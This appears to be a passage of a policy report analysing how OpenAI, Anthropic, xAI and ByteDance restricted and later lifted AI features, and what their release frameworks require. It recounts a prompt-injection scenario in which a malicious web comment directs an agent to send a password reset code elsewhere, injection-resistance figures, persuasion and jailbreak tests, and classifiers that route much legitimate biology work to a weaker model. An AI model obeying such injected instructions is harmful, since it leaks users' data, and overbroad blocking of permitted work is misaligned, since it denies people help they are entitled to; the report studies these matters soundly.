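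The order of events suggests that public anger and the threat of legal action led to the new limits. Musk's companies had presented Grok's permissiveness as an advantage over its rivals, and they restricted it only after governments intervened. In 2022 Maarten Sap, an outside researcher who tested DALL·E 2, told the Washington Post that asking whether OpenAI was acting responsibly was the wrong question, because the United States had so few laws against harmful uses of the technology. Grok's case partly supports him. Regulators could act against a company that hadn't restricted itself, but only after people had made the images.

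ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, acted sooner. It began offering its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. Within days, the Chinese video maker Pan Tianhong showed that the model produced speech that sounded like him from a photograph of his face, though he had given it no recording of his voice. ByteDance suspended the use of real people's photographs as references and required users to verify themselves with a live recording before creating a digital double. OpenAI had used a similar method for cameos.

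ByteDance had withdrawn the feature before there was evidence of harm on the scale of Grok's. But its restriction covered uploaded photographs, so users could still describe famous people in words. The filmmaker Ruairi Robinson soon posted a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he said he had made with a two-line prompt. Film studios and SAG-AFTRA protested, and ByteDance promised to strengthen its protections against the unauthorised use of likenesses. Since 2022, by contrast, OpenAI had placed separate limits on editing uploaded faces and on depicting public figures.

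The companies behind Grok and Seedance 2.0 imposed limits even though some users could switch to competing tools. They accepted that risk because they faced a more immediate threat from governments, studios and people whose likenesses they had used. OpenAI faced much less of this pressure in September 2022, when few people had seen what image generators could do with a stranger's photograph.

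## Whether stated conditions govern the lifting: features held back in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI loosened its rules on real faces in 2022 and 2025 without having published a standard that its filters had to meet first. By 2025 the leading developers had written policies on when they could release a dangerous model, and they sometimes explained at launch why a feature was missing. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far these policies and explanations committed the developers: OpenAI's deep research tool, the memory of its ChatGPT agent, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models.

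### Deep research and the persuasion tests

Deep research searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025, first for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Developers couldn't use it through the API until 26 June, 144 days later.

Worries about persuasion, which OpenAI discussed at some length in February, are a plausible but undocumented explanation for this gap. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates the model as a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that the model wrote impressive arguments but was slow and costly to run, and that customers could use it only a limited number of times. Somebody running a mass propaganda campaign would probably choose a cheaper and faster model. This argument is weaker for an API, which lets a customer's software send requests automatically. But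 the card doesn't give persuasion as a reason for keeping the model out of the API, and OpenAI set no condition for adding it.

OpenAI did publish persuasion tests. In the first, the deep research model replied to people on a Reddit forum who had invited others to change their opinions. Human graders scored its replies higher for persuasiveness than real replies from the forum roughly 80% to 90% of the time. In the second, the model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had been told it had just received $100. It obtained a payment in 36% of 1,000 conversations. In the third, the model tried to get GPT-4o to use a secret word without GPT-4o guessing what the word was. It succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had already released. On this test alone, OpenAI would have had more reason to withhold o3-mini from the API than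 the deep research model.

OpenAI thought the tests missed much of the danger. Real influence campaigns depend on tailoring messages to people, distributing them widely and repeating them over time. The company wrote that it was "currently reconsidering" how to assess persuasion, but didn't describe a better test or give a date for one.

OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy any model that it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Deep research had therefore already met the only published condition for release, so the wait for the API must have had another cause. Unfinished work on persuasion, a shortage of computing power or ordinary engineering could have contributed.

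OpenAI finished reconsidering on 15 April, when its updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks before a release. The framework now covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would instead rely on its ban on political campaigning and on investigating misuse after release. The next day, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

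Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion calls for a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He pointed out that the old policy's highest threshold described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief, which would be dangerous in many ways besides election propaganda.

Ten weeks after the policy changed, OpenAI added deep research to the API. *Two new additions to the API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the API models as the same ones that powered the tool in ChatGPT, so the delay hadn't produced a safer version for developers. OpenAI also offered a version based on the smaller o4-mini. In February it had argued that propagandists would prefer something cheaper and faster than deep research, and the o4-mini version was closer to that.

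OpenAI seems not to have had a better persuasion test by then. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, still calls the company's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and describes monitoring after release as a better remedy than testing before it. If concerns about persuasion did delay the API, OpenAI lifted the restriction because it had stopped requiring those concerns to be resolved first, even though they remained unresolved.

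### ChatGPT agent's memory

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read a user's email or files to complete a task. OpenAI launched it with ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts it keeps about a user from earlier conversations, switched off. OpenAI said this was because attackers might use hidden instructions to steal those facts.

In an attack of this kind, called a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or other text that the agent is likely to read, and the agent may mistake them for instructions from its user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While looking at restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment telling it to find a password reset code in the user's email and send it to another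 website. With memory switched on, the attacker could ask for anything ChatGPT had remembered about the user, including information unrelated to the task.

The agent's test results made this a reasonable precaution. OpenAI tested how often the agent resisted such attacks when using its visual browser, and compared it with an o3-based version of Operator, an earlier browsing agent.

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with o3 resisted |
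|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Making the agent fetch data and send it out | 67% | 75% |

The new agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but slightly worse at protecting data. About a third of the attacks in the last row succeeded. However, OpenAI tested the model alone, without the product's filters and requests for confirmation, so real attacks should have succeeded less often.

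Switching off memory removed one target but left others at least as valuable. Users could still connect their email, and most people's inboxes contain more secrets than a chatbot's notes about them. But a user chooses to connect an inbox and can disconnect it before a risky task. Memory would have been available in every task unless the user remembered to turn it off.

OpenAI wrote only that it "may revisit" the restriction, though the table contains almost everything needed for a real condition. OpenAI could have promised to restore memory once the agent and its filters together resisted, say, 99% of attempts to fetch and send data, with an outside security company choosing the attacks. It had hired several such companies to test the agent before launch.

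There is no clear record of OpenAI restoring memory to this product. OpenAI's help page on the agent lists the safeguards and remaining risks without mentioning memory, and now begins with a notice that ChatGPT agent is no longer available. OpenAI directs users to a newer agent, ChatGPT Work. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) dates its release to 9 July 2026, almost a year after ChatGPT agent launched. As with Sora, any limit still in force ended when the product closed.

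Other OpenAI agents did get access to stored information. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* advertises company agents that have memory and can "remember what they've learned". Those memories may be notes about the agent's work, which would be less sensitive than personal facts about a user. In its web browser, Atlas, OpenAI let an agent access browsing history and act on sites where the user was logged in. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes different limits for that agent. It can't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it pauses on sensitive sites, such as banks' sites, to make sure the user is watching.

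OpenAI gave the Atlas agent this access without having solved prompt injection, which it still called "an open challenge" when it described how it was strengthening Atlas against such attacks. It had evidently decided that an agent could hold personal information if the company limited what the agent could do with it. This approach is defensible, but nobody could have predicted it from the explanation OpenAI gave in July 2025.

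### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic came closer to stating a condition in advance. When it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it said it hoped to give all its users models of that ability once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough and launched Claude Fable 5.

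Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but it let the public use Fable 5 for most work, though not for advanced hacking. It released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the American government.

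Classifiers enforce the difference by checking for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 can still be misused, but customers could use it anyway, so its answers add little new risk.

A false alarm does less harm when the developer sends the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A student who asks how a famous computer virus spread will probably get a good answer from Opus 4.8, and might not care which model wrote it. The developer can therefore set its classifiers to flag more doubtful requests. Anthropic did this deliberately, writing that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

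### What the routing costs legitimate users

Anthropic reported that the classifiers sent a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most customers lost little. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured Fable 5 with the routing switched on, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that it still came first on the company's index, four points ahead of the next model, Opus 4.8.

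The average doesn't show the large differences between professions. Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions and nearly all of those trigger the classifiers. Biologists would then lose the new model for nearly all their work, even though the overall figure stayed under 5%.

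They would also lose it where it was most useful to them. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. The company planned to let a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry limits, and to expand that group over time.

Anthropic admitted that some of the flagged requests were harmless, but it is hard to tell how many because the 5% figure combines false alarms with correct flags. OpenAI had reported false alarms separately for GPT-4o's image generator.

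Companies faced a different drawback, data retention. Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. A law firm that had promised clients not to let outsiders store their documents might have had to stay with an older model.

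Some limits on Fable 5 were due to a shortage of computing capacity, not concerns about misuse. Anthropic included the model in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use separately until the company had enough capacity. Subscribers who stopped using the model then might have mistakenly blamed the safety rules. A capacity shortage had also affected GPT-4's image input.

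### Whether Anthropic met its own condition

Anthropic published a good deal of evidence about the safeguards with the release. It had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside testing organisations hadn't found one for long hacking tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

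In one of Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Nobody in the test was trying to get around the classifiers, so the result shows that they detect ordinary hacking requests but doesn't show that they would stop a skilled attacker who disguised one.

The standard had also become more modest. In April Anthropic had spoken of reliably preventing misuse. In June it wrote that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for it to catch the people using them before they did much damage. The new aim is sensible and probably more honest. But Anthropic had set no pass mark, so an outsider reading the April statement couldn't have known that a government institute's partial progress towards a jailbreak would be acceptable.

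Competition doesn't easily explain the date. By Anthropic's figures, which Axios cites, the new model outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on every benchmark, so no rival was selling something better to the public, though Anthropic may have expected one to do so soon. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to sell its best model to everybody, and it was charging less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The broad classifiers suggest that it chose to release the model early and accept more false alarms, instead of waiting until it could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately.

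Anthropic said it would narrow the filters as quickly as it could, but gave no date and no target for false alarms. The best-documented change after the launch was the notice it added about weaker help with machine-learning research, which disclosed that limit but did not remove it. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it, but gave no reason in the short notices on its launch page.

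In November 2026 Anthropic decided to hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. We would expect this from a company that takes its condition seriously, since filters that are adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. The condition also matters more now, because the release of a whole model depends on it. As with OpenAI's image filters, outsiders will need error rates on the same tests from before and after the pause to judge whether the filters have improved.

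### What the written policies require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the most detailed procedure for deciding on a release. Staff first test whether a model has reached a "High" level of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches this level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If a model reaches "High" in any area, staff write a report on its safeguards, and a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the decision.

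The first half of this procedure is fairly testable, because OpenAI describes what a dangerous model can do. The second half depends on the word "sufficiently". Staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish that score before the release.

The earlier version of the policy had a simpler rule that barred the release of any model rated above medium after safeguards. To apply it, OpenAI repeated the tests of dangerous ability on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI had good reason to abandon this method, since a model that refuses every test question will look harmless even if a jailbreak would make it answer them all. The new approach examines each safeguard directly, which should produce better decisions, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has followed it.

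OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds a requirement that the company record why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. These would in effect be conditions for restoring a restriction, and publishing them would let outsiders notice when one had been met. The framework also uses a much lower bar for serious harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

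The European Union's code of practice lists staged access only as an example of a safety measure, so a developer can comply without using it. The code lets developers define the levels of risk they will accept, though those levels should be measurable. It also normally requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

| Text | Testable condition for release | Outside check | Time limit on a restriction |
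|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | For dangerous abilities, but not for safeguards | Only if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and testers are available | None |
| Anthropic's statements on Mythos and Fable 5 | "Reliably prevent misuse", with no pass mark | Outside testers took part but had no veto | None |
| EU code of practice | The developer defines measurable levels of risk | Normally required, with exceptions | None |

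None of these texts gives a date by which a restriction must end, with good reason, because a developer with a fixed date might have to release something dangerous or break its word. A date for reviewing the restriction would avoid this problem. OpenAI set one in February 2019, when it promised to discuss its decision on GPT-2 again in six months, and it published evidence when it released each larger model. It reviews the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but that doesn't oblige it to revisit any particular feature. OpenAI could easily have promised to report on ChatGPT agent's memory after six months.

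The Preparedness Framework also does not cover most of the features that developers have held back. A copied voice, a forged photograph or stolen personal notes can ruin somebody's life, but none is likely to kill thousands of people. OpenAI can therefore restrict or release such features without going through this procedure. The staged release board that the Stanford researchers proposed would at least have considered early access to a model whatever kind of harm it might cause.

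### The clause on competitors

Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements for the same kind of risk. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support this.

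The reasoning is the familiar marginal-risk argument. The public announcement improves on 2022, when outsiders had to guess whether Stable Diffusion had influenced OpenAI's decision on face uploads.

But the comparison with the rival sets a low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. Safeguards that stopped 60% would still be stronger. Only OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk, which is difficult to check, could then rule out the weaker safeguards. If every other developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company could lower the minimum for all of them, much as the least careful seller does in voice cloning.

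Under a second passage, which may matter more in practice, the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it judges a model's safeguards. Competitors can therefore affect an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI never formally lowers its requirements, and OpenAI has to announce a change only when it formally lowers them.
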